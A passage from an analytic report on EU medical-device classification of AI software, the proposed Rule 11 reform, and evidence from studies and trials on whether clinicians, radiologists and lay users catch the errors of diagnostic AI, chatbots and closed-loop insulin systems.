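Taken literally, Rule 11 would also put a lot of software in class III, because almost any wrong medical information could kill someone in some circumstances. To avoid this, the MDCG's guidance on software classification applies the rule together with a grid that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published in 2014. The grid combines the patient's situation (critical, serious or non-serious) with the significance of the software's information. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper by the trade association for medical imaging and health IT companies, quotes the forum's definitions. Software "drives" clinical management if it guides the next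 test or treatment, for example by triaging patients or aiding a diagnosis. It only "informs" clinical management if its output will not trigger any immediate or near-term action. The highest level of significance is for software that itself treats or diagnoses.

The MDCG's guidance matches the grid to the MDR classes as follows:

| Patient's situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
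|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Rule 22 puts a therapeutic device in class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that significantly determines how the device manages the patient. Its examples are closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators. COCIR adds software that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy for critical mental illness and includes a diagnostic function.

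Software that drives another device or influences its use generally falls in the same class as that device, according to the Finnish regulator Fimea. The software in a surgical robot therefore takes the robot's class, which is IIa or IIb according to COCIR.

### Three products classified

The mammography software aids a diagnosis, so it drives clinical management. A missed cancer can be fatal, which suggests that the situation is critical and the software belongs in class IIb. The manufacturer might argue that the situation is only serious, and the class therefore IIa, because screening findings rarely need action within hours. A strict notified body might point to the word "death" in Rule 11 and ask for class III. Class IIb seems the most plausible result, but Rule 11 could be read to support any of the three.

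The symptom software also drives clinical management, since the forum lists triage as an example of this. If it accepts chest pain as a symptom, it must handle critical situations, so it would probably be in class IIb as well. A version restricted to colds and hay fever would be in class IIa.

An insulin pump that measures glucose and adjusts the dose by itself is in class III, because Rule 22 expressly names closed-loop systems. If the software only suggested a dose for the patient to inject, it would instead fall under Rule 11, probably in class IIb. Here the class does depend on whether a person has to act on the output before treatment is given.

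### What the class leaves out

Rule 22 is an exception. For software that only diagnoses, the class depends on the illness and how the information is used, and hardly at all on whether anyone reviews the output. The table compares the three products with the autonomous devices already on the market.

| Device | Class | Who receives the output | Who reviews it before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
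| IDx-DR | IIa | Primary care staff | Nobody |
| Mammography software | Probably IIb | Radiologist | The radiologist |
| Symptom software | Probably IIb | Patient | Only the patient |
| ChestLink | IIb | Radiology department | Nobody, if the X-ray is "normal" |
| DERM | III | Hospital skin cancer service | Nobody, if it discharges the patient autonomously |
| Closed-loop insulin pump | III | Patient | Nobody |

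A device's risk class does not determine the level of oversight it needs. If it did, the mammography software, the symptom software and ChestLink would all need the same arrangements. But a rule that suits the radiologist, such as recording an independent opinion first, would be useless to the patient and would defeat the purpose of ChestLink. Going by class, IDx-DR would need the least oversight of the six devices, although nobody at the practice can interpret its images.

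A device's risk class partly reflects how badly an error could harm the patient, and severity is part of the risk that oversight must match under Article 14. COCIR explains that notified bodies check more of the technical documentation in the higher classes, and that class III devices need a clinical investigation, with some exceptions. However, the consultancy Johner Institute notes that the general safety and performance requirements in Annex I differ little between classes. Notified bodies are therefore more likely to check a manufacturer's oversight plan thoroughly in a higher class, but the law does not prescribe a different plan.

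Rule 11 does not mention the user, so the skin lesion software is in the same class whether the manufacturer sells it to dermatologists or to the public.

Under the IVDR, a test's class can depend on who uses it. Rule 4 puts tests that lay people perform on themselves in class C, except for a few, including pregnancy, fertility and cholesterol tests, which are in class B. A laboratory test that no other rule covers is in class B by default, so selling the same test for home use usually moves it up a class. The manufacturer of a self-test must also give the notified body the results of studies with intended users. Oversight of the skin software would require similar evidence, but the MDR has no equivalent rule for software that lay people use to assess themselves.

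In a note to its 2014 document, the regulators' forum said that software for lay users in a serious situation, without support from specialised professionals, should count as software for a critical situation. In the grid, this would move a tool that drives clinical management from class IIa to IIb. Rule 11 contains no such adjustment. Adding one would be a modest change and would deal with the clearest gap.

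### The US test for decision support

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device can depend on who uses it. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline. It must provide its recommendations to a healthcare professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

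The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency applies these conditions. The FDA doubts that a professional can review the basis for a recommendation when a decision is urgent, so it generally treats software for time-critical decisions as a device. Under the revision, it no longer intends to enforce device requirements merely because software offers a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

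Suppose a program reads a patient's record and recommends an antibiotic, showing the guideline and test results behind its choice. If the program is meant for doctors making non-urgent decisions, it can fall outside US device regulation. If it advises patients directly, it fails the third condition and remains a device, although the FDA does not enforce device requirements for some low-risk software. In the EU, both versions would be in class IIa or higher under Rule 11, so Article 14 would apply if the program is an AI system.

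The US test captures a difference that Rule 11 misses, but it would not help much with the products discussed here, because software that analyses mammograms, retinal photographs, chest X-rays or skin lesions is a device in the US whoever uses it. The test also requires only that professionals be able to review the basis for a recommendation. Doctors who have thirty seconds per patient may accept the antibiotic without opening the guideline. Once software is exempt, the FDA does not check before sale whether professionals review its recommendations or whether their review improves the result.

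### The proposed new Rule 11

The European Commission's proposal of December 2025, COM(2025) 1023, would rewrite Rule 11 to make class I the starting point. *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that Commission policy officer Nada Alkhayat said the aim was to keep software with little effect on patients out of high classes and to follow the forum's grid more closely. She admitted that putting a grid into legal language was "very complicated".

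Under the proposed wording, which COCIR reproduces, software is in class I unless its output is for one of the following:

- **Class III:** a critical situation with a risk of causing death or irreversible deterioration.
- **Class IIb:** a serious situation with a risk of causing serious deterioration or a surgical intervention, or driving clinical management in a critical situation.
- **Class IIa:** a non-serious situation, driving clinical management in a serious situation, or informing it in a critical or serious one.

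Lawyers disagree about the new rule's effect. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) predicts that it will allow class I for software now in class IIa, which includes most apps for patients managing their own condition. It also warns that "serious" and "critical" are too open to interpretation. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the change modest and predicts that almost all medical software will stay in class IIa or higher.

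The disagreement is largely about the words "in a non-serious situation". If they cover all software for non-serious situations, class I is practically empty, as COCIR objects. If they refer only to software that itself treats or diagnoses, as the grid suggests, software that drives or informs clinical management in non-serious situations moves from class IIa to class I. That software occupies two of the grid's nine cells, and the other seven keep their present class. The second reading fits the Commission's stated aim much better, but the first is closer to the text. COCIR also points out that where several parts of a rule apply, the highest class prevails. Software that merely informs doctors about a critical illness could then fall in class III instead of IIa, depending on what the "risk of causing death" refers to.

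Under the reading that follows the grid, the software that moved to class I would no longer need a notified body, so Article 14 would stop applying to it unless it had a measuring function or fell under Annex III. COCIR's examples of software for non-serious situations include tools that predict the risk of migraine or help manage cholesterol. If someone used a migraine app to check a sudden headache, and it told them they probably had a migraine when they had a brain haemorrhage, the error could be fatal. The manufacturer would still have to consider this misuse under the MDR, but no notified body would check its reasoning.

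The wording of the intended purpose would also matter more. COCIR fears that manufacturers would try to get their software into class I by describing it as "informing" decisions instead of "driving" them. On the grid reading, choosing between those words would not affect whether software falls into class I. Manufacturers would gain more by calling a condition "non-serious", or by writing that their software "aids" a diagnosis when it effectively makes one.

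The proposal would also let hospitals transfer in-house devices to other health institutions when public health or patient safety justifies it. Staff there would then use software they did not build, and whose failures they may not know, without the protection of Article 14. The proposal would also remove devices in every class from most of the AI Act, making the threshold irrelevant for them, but that is part of a separate dispute about which law should govern medical AI.

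None of this is law yet. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, warned the same day that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) reports that the full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027, and the Commission expects adoption in the second quarter.

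### Could oversight determine the class instead?

COCIR proposes the opposite approach, in which the level of professional oversight would help determine a device's risk class. COCIR would replace the distinction between driving and informing with one based on whether a healthcare professional oversees the output.

| | Critical situation | Serious situation | Non-serious situation |
|---|---|---|---|
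| No professional oversight | III | IIb | I |
| Professional oversight | IIa | IIa | I |

This would correct Rule 11's omission of users. COCIR argues that a high-risk AI system warrants a higher class if patients can use it without professional oversight. An app that checks patients' smartphone photographs for melanoma would be in class III without professional oversight and in class IIa with it. COCIR also argues that authorities can check oversight by asking concrete questions, such as whether a professional reviews the output before anyone acts on it and can reject it. Those questions are easier to answer than whether software "drives" or "informs".

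The difficulty is COCIR's broad definition of oversight. It covers a doctor accepting or rejecting each result, but also a doctor monitoring the software's performance over time, for example on a dashboard. The melanoma app's manufacturer could hire a dermatologist to watch monthly figures and claim a class two steps lower, even though no professional would look at any patient's photograph. COCIR says that oversight must be real and effective. But a lower class also means less scrutiny by the notified body, which would then be less likely to properly test the claim of oversight that justified that class. A narrower definition, limited to review before the output takes effect, would rule out claims based only on monitoring. It would also put every autonomous diagnostic device for serious or critical conditions in class IIb or III, including IDx-DR, which is now in IIa.

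COCIR would prefer no class III for independent software. It reports that EUDAMED, the EU's device database, contained only three class III software entries in April 2026, all for programming implanted nerve stimulators. This count is weak evidence that such software is rare. It did not include DERM, possibly because registration was not yet compulsory.

### How to test whether class is a good proxy

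Risk class is a good guide to the level of oversight only if devices in the same class need similar oversight and devices in higher classes need more. Researchers could test this by sampling devices from each class, showing their intended users a mix of right and wrong outputs, and counting how many serious errors would reach a patient. If the results differed much more between classes than within them, regulators could set oversight by class and rarely get the level wrong. Researchers could also give the same product descriptions to several notified bodies. If one put the symptom software in class IIa and another put it in IIb, a rule that tied oversight to class would set different requirements for the same software.

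A more direct test would keep the class constant and change the users. In the invented skin lesion example, missed cancers rose from about 6 with dermatologists to 29 with lay users of the same software. If real studies found even a quarter of that difference, class alone could not determine how much oversight a device needs. The case for leaving users out of Rule 11 would be much stronger if trained and lay users caught similar shares of errors.

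The threshold for Article 14 needs a different test, because it only has to separate devices that need some oversight from those that need none. Including a harmless device mostly costs the manufacturer money, since Article 14 requires only measures that match the risk, but excluding a dangerous one leaves its users without the protections of Articles 14 and 26. This favours a low threshold. The current Rule 11 provides one, perhaps by accident, by keeping nearly all medical software out of class I.

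If the reform moves some software into class I, researchers could compare what happens to its users before and after the change. For example, a study could follow consenting users of a headache app and check their hospital records for serious conditions that the app had classified as migraine. Incident reports would not be enough, because a patient who wrongly stayed at home may never learn that the software was at fault.

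## Whether the intended users can catch the device's errors

Human review protects patients only if the reviewers notice wrong outputs. That is why the same software needed different safeguards for dermatologists, family doctors and the public in the invented skin lesion example. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, warns that keeping a human in the loop relies on the assumption that people will review outputs effectively and consistently, which is not always true. Researchers have tested this assumption by knowingly giving people wrong outputs.

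### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

The clearest result comes from an earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

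| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of readers performed almost equally well when the system's suggestions were correct. With wrong suggestions, the very experienced readers did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones but still misjudged over half of the mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions that these figures do not carry over directly to practice because the system was simulated. The correct and wrong suggestions also accompanied different mammograms, so harder images could explain part of the difference in performance between the two conditions.

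In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by using a commercial product and showing readers the same cases twice. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. For the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also fixated slightly less often on these images with AI, which suggests that they searched less thoroughly.

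By contrast, on 14 cancer-free cases that the software had wrongly marked as suspicious, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such case, in which the software marked three regions but scored none above 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. Because readers may dismiss false marks, the researchers advise manufacturers to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, but without adding many more marks. Reading took 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

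This was a pilot study, and the AI reading always came second. Other research on mammography is more favourable. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI and looked longer at suspicious areas. According to Hall (2025), the 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, and their AUC, a measure of how well they separated cancers from healthy images, was 4% higher with AI, but their sensitivity and specificity did not differ.

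The two findings are compatible, because AI can help readers overall while making them worse at catching its errors. Suppose the software finds a share *s* of all cancers. With its help, readers detect *g* percentage points more of those cancers and, as in the study by Taib and colleagues, 32 points fewer of the rest. They find more cancers overall if:

*g* × *s* > 32 × (1 − *s*)

The software found 26 of the 40 cancers (65%) in that study's test set, so *g* would have to exceed 17 points. If the software found 90%, a gain of 3.6 points would be enough. A manufacturer could therefore honestly show that radiologists perform better with its product and still be wrong to list them as the safeguard against tumours the product leaves unmarked.

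### Why experience is a poor guide to who benefits

Even if experienced radiologists resist wrong suggestions better, their experience may not predict how much AI helps them. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) had 140 radiologists estimate the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays with and without AI. Some improved with AI and some got worse, but years of experience, a specialism in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict which. Radiologists who were less accurate without AI did not reliably gain more from it either.

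The AI's accuracy mattered much more. When its estimate was within 20 points of the truth on a 100-point scale, the radiologists' error shrank by 0.7 points on average. When the AI was off by more than 80 points, their error grew by almost 17 points. Only 371 readings were in that group, compared with about 176,000 in the most accurate one.

Dratsch and colleagues measured how readers perform when the AI is wrong, whereas Yu and colleagues mainly measured the average effect over all cases, most of which the AI got nearly right. If *e* is the AI's error rate, *G* a reader's gain when it is right and *L* the loss when it is wrong, the average effect is:

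(1 − *e*) × *G* − *e* × *L*

Suppose inexperienced readers both gain and lose four times as much as experienced ones. The figures below are invented.

| Readers | *G* | *L* | Average effect if 5% of outputs are wrong | If 20% are wrong | If 30% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 4 | 16 | +3.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Experienced | 1 | 4 | +0.75 | 0 | −0.5 |

If the AI were wrong 20% of the time, a study of average effects would find no difference between the groups, even though the AI's errors do four times as much damage to the inexperienced. In Dratsch's experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong.

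A small study of brain scans suggests that less experienced users are more easily swayed by a device's errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without commercial software that marks aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. With the software, the three least experienced readers found all the aneurysms instead of 69%, but their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a drop that could be due to chance in so small a group. In 30 readings of harmless vessels that the software had wrongly marked, they rated the vessel as certainly normal 19 times without the software and only 7 times with it. The three most experienced readers did so 19 times in both conditions.

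Those inexperienced readers had worked in neuroradiology for a year at most. Yu and colleagues divided their radiologists at the median of six years, which could hide a weakness confined to the first year or two. Reviews are inconclusive. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covered 45 studies and found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI, though not consistently. A meta-analysis, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, found that junior clinicians using AI performed worse than senior ones, but only after adjusting for the type of scan.

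Legal concerns, as well as a lack of knowledge, can stop people from overruling a device. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it. A more senior reader might have the same worry.

### General clinicians and flawed advice

Hospital doctors often have to judge AI outputs outside their own specialty. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment by Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding and colleagues, published in 2023. The 457 participants, who were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and decided whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. The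 researchers then showed them predictions from a standard model and from one deliberately given a systematic bias. Half of the clinicians also saw an image-based explanation of each prediction.

| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Systematically biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations were meant to expose the bias, but they recovered only about 2 of the 11 points, which could be chance. The confidence interval runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of 7, so a modest benefit remains possible. Jabbour says a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it conveys. If a model overestimates pneumonia in old people, a highlighted patch of lung would look reasonable and would not show that the patient's age had driven the prediction.

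Specialists don't seem to get much more from explanations. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* includes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, not a significant further improvement. Jackson and colleagues warn that explanations can even increase trust in incorrect recommendations. A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that a heat map enables users to interpret outputs as Article 14 requires.

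Language models broaden the problem because they answer questions in every specialty and always sound fluent. The 2025 randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave one group the advice unchanged and inserted errors into the other group's advice on three of the cases.

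The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the three flawed cases account for the whole difference, the physicians lost about 28 points on each of them. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All participants had training and access to ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether the training helped or whether flawed advice is worse than none. But it does show that a general course on AI is not a sufficient safeguard, even when physicians are free to ignore the output.

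A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, changed the interface instead. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians worked with advice from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average of ratings from three different language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

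This is the most encouraging result for general clinicians, because the warning gave them some evidence about the case in front of them. However, the warning came from other AI models. These may be good at detecting errors inserted by researchers, but if they all make the same mistake about a rare disease, the light will be green when the physician most needs a warning.

### Members of the public and medical chatbots

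Lay users must decide what to tell the software as well as judge its answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave them written scenarios of everyday medical problems. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or trusted websites.

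| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people with language models and was significantly better at identifying conditions.

Some of the models' knowledge was lost in conversation with real users, where the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, often because people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information. Users then filtered out very few of the wrong suggestions. Of the conditions the models mentioned, 34% were correct, compared with about 39% of those the users finally listed. Two users described almost the same symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around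 the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room and had no obvious way to discover that this was wrong. A few users did manage to steer a conversation away from a mistake.

These models date from 2024, and current ones know far more medicine. Bean and colleagues were unsure whether such progress would help real users or widen the gap between what a model can do alone and what people achieve with it. Their participants were also reading about an illness they did not have.

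Newer evidence comes mostly from tests without lay users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched in January 2026, on 60 cases written by clinicians. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that part of the failure in such tests comes from how researchers ask the questions. Products built for one purpose may do better. The introduction to *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* notes that prospective studies of dedicated symptom checkers suggest carefully engineered ones can be acceptably safe.

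Better software would make fewer errors, but there is little sign that patients would catch those that remained. In an earlier study, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants could not distinguish AI answers from doctors' answers and were willing to act on inaccurate ones. It is unknown how many would have done so. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a scoping review, found that evidence on whether people follow such advice comes largely from their stated intentions.

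### Closed-loop insulin delivery: the wearer as overseer

Closed-loop insulin delivery shows that lay people can oversee some high-risk devices, although the chatbot results might suggest otherwise. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, usually every five minutes, and an algorithm adjusts the flow from an insulin pump. The algorithm can make 288 decisions a day, and the person in charge is usually the wearer or, for a small child, a parent. In most systems the wearer still has to enter meals. Article 14 applies if the algorithm counts as AI.

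Wearers can catch the device's errors because they can check it against other evidence. A fingerprick test measures glucose independently of the sensor. Many people also feel shaky or sweaty when their glucose is low, although some lose these warning signs after years of diabetes. A wrong dose usually shows up in the readings within hours, whereas a patient wrongly reassured by a chatbot may feel no different until the disease is advanced.

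The design must also give the wearer enough time to react, which is the purpose of dose limits. In an invented example, one unit of insulin lowers a wearer's glucose by 2.5 mmol/L and the system aims for 6. If the true level is already 6 but a faulty sensor reads 12, the algorithm would deliver 2.4 extra units, enough in theory to bring the true level to zero. If the system may deliver only 0.6 extra units before it requires a fingerprick test, glucose falls only to 4.5, still above 3.9, the usual threshold for low glucose. The drawback is that if the sensor is right and the level really is 12, the same 0.6 units would lower it only to 10.5, and the wearer would have to confirm the reading to get more.

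Limits, alarms and training have to fit together for each kind of failure, roughly as follows.

| Failure | What the device should do | What the wearer has to be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads too high | Limit automatic doses | Do a fingerprick test when the reading and the symptoms disagree; take fast-acting sugar if glucose is low |
| Glucose is falling quickly | Reduce or stop insulin; sound an alarm before the level is dangerous | Wake up and eat, or have someone else who receives the alarm |
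| Sensor signal is lost | Return to a preset background rate and say so | Measure glucose by hand and run the pump manually |
| Insulin does not reach the body | Sound an alarm for a blockage or for persistently high glucose | Test for ketones, inject insulin with a pen and replace the tubing |

The last failure shows why the wearer needs training. If the tube has slipped out of the skin, the pump may detect no blockage and record every dose as delivered. The algorithm will respond to the rising glucose with more insulin, which won't enter the body either. Only a person can replace the tube. Training should therefore consist of doing these tasks under supervision, repeated periodically because a wearer may go a year without needing some of them.

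Too many alarms can undo this, because someone woken by false warnings three nights in a row may well silence the next one. A sensible design lets wearers adjust the less important alerts but not switch off the one for dangerously low glucose. Even then, a person who lives alone and sleeps through alarms may not be able to oversee the device safely at night, however well they understand it.

### What the user group can justify in the design

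**Training.** *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for their duties under the AI Act, which include assigning trained overseers. A manufacturer can reasonably rely on training that teaches users to do something specific, such as measuring glucose another way or searching dense breast tissue, where the software often misses tumours. Given the results of the trial in Pakistan, it would be hard to justify relying on a general course about AI and its biases.

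Interface design can make up for some differences between users. For lay people, the obvious improvement is software that asks about symptoms they left out. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reports interviews with 33 people about such prototypes, one of which asked four to ten clarifying questions before answering. These questions address incomplete information but do not help a user recognise a wrong answer. For professionals, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output and making users feel accountable for their decisions, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. But in the study by Yu and colleagues, the AI showed radiologists only probabilities, and large errors still misled them.

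Restricting a device to specialists makes sense if tests show that they catch errors other users miss. Job titles and years in practice are weak evidence that they do. Yu and colleagues propose measuring each radiologist's response to the AI before deciding whether to provide it. This is fairer than judging by seniority, but individual results are imprecise. If a radiologist catches 7 of 10 wrong outputs, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 35% to 93%. Hospitals would also have to retest people on new cases, because some of the best first scores will be due to luck. A lack of medical training does not by itself justify banning lay use, since people without that training already use insulin pumps.

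**Compulsory referral.** When users cannot catch an error, the manufacturer can route the case to someone who can. The referral must cover the outputs that carry the risk. If symptom software sent a nurse only the cases it rated urgent, patients it had falsely reassured would still stay at home. It would be better to refer anyone who reports certain symptoms, regardless of the model's output, as well as cases where the model's confidence is low. The nurse should also question the patient afresh, since a transcript will lack anything the patient forgot to type. Referring everyone would be safest in theory, but the software would then only delay patients in reaching a nurse.

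### A usability study that would settle the matter

The dispute over any given device is about how many of its serious errors the intended users correct, which researchers can measure. For example, the manufacturer of the mammography software might assume in its risk assessment that radiologists will find half of the cancers the software leaves unmarked.

The researchers would collect real cases in which the software failed, because errors invented for a study may be easier to spot. They would mix these with a much larger number of cases it got right. Each radiologist would read some cases with the software and others without it, and every case would be read both ways. Comparing the two sets of readings would show whether the software makes radiologists worse at finding the cancers it misses, as it did in the study by Taib and colleagues. The researchers would also count the correct marks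 that radiologists dismiss.

It is better to recruit many users than to show many errors to a few. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so 400 answers from ten people contain less information than 400 answers from 200 people. If each user sees *m* wrong outputs, and *ρ* is the correlation between one user's answers, the total number of answers *N* is worth only about this many independent ones:

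*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With an assumed correlation of 0.1 and a true catch rate near 50%, the options compare as follows.

| Users | Wrong outputs each | Equivalent independent answers | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 82 | ±11 points |
| 40 | 10 | 211 | ±7 points |
| 200 | 2 | 364 | ±5 points |

The last option is also the most realistic. If each person reads 40 cases, only one in twenty outputs is wrong, so readers do not come to expect errors. Recruiting 200 breast radiologists would be expensive, and a manufacturer might have to settle for 40 radiologists, but 200 members of the public are easy to find for symptom software.

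Studies of whether users can catch a device's errors must recruit people who resemble its intended users. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 patients at a primary care clinic completed a conversation with an AI system before an urgent care visit. They tended to be younger than the clinic's urgent care patients overall, more than half of whom were over 60. A study of symptom software that recruited the same way could miss the users most likely to struggle. Simulated patients are not a substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models, the simulated users identified relevant conditions in 61% of cases, far more often than the real participants had, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

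Studies should measure users' actions, such as recalling a patient for more tests or calling an ambulance. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that studies focused on trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians. If the device offers explanations, the study should include some false ones. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test of an insulin-dosing model in which the developers secretly shuffled the explanations in ten cases to check for blind belief. If users are just as confident with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the manufacturer cannot count the explanations as a safeguard.

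The manufacturer should set the pass mark before the study begins. If radiologists find 60% of the unmarked cancers, give or take 7 points, the assumption in the risk assessment holds. If they find 40%, the manufacturer has to make the software miss fewer cancers, change the interface and test again, or stop relying on radiologists to control this risk. It should then repeat the study with its other user groups. If general radiologists did as well as breast specialists, there would be no reason to restrict the software to specialists.

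## Whether more human review makes patients safer

Even when users catch some of a device's errors, patients may be no better off, because review takes time, reviewers reject some correct outputs, and other patients need the same staff. The most direct evidence comes from breast screening. Many programmes already have two radiologists read every mammogram, so researchers could test whether the second reading is still worthwhile once AI is available.

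### MASAI: one radiologist or two

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI in 2021 and 2022. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read every mammogram, and a second read only those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Lund University says the software also marked suspicious findings.

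| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The figures in the first row come from the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The rest come from Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after screening has found nothing, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's last one. If radiologists had missed more dangerous tumours because they read less, those tumours should have appeared as interval cancers.

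Gommers and colleagues tested whether AI raised the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings, by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly ruled out an increase of that size. Because this range includes increases, the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although the news site ecancer reported the 12% as a reduction.

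Screening with AI was more sensitive, finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have been discovered within two years without AI. Finding them early may have spared some women worse disease but led others to have treatment they never needed. The position paper favours the first possibility because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

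MASAI added AI software and removed many of the second readings at the same time. It shows that this combination was about as safe as double reading, but not whether using AI and still double reading every mammogram would have been safer still. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* gives some reason to concentrate second readings on mammograms with high scores. In that retrospective study, the version of the software used in MASAI gave the top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had detected. It gave the top score to only 45% of interval cancers, so MASAI's rule would have sent more than half of them to a single radiologist. But ordinary screening had already missed those cancers once, and it is not obvious that another ordinary reading would find them.

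### PRAIM: what radiologists add to the software

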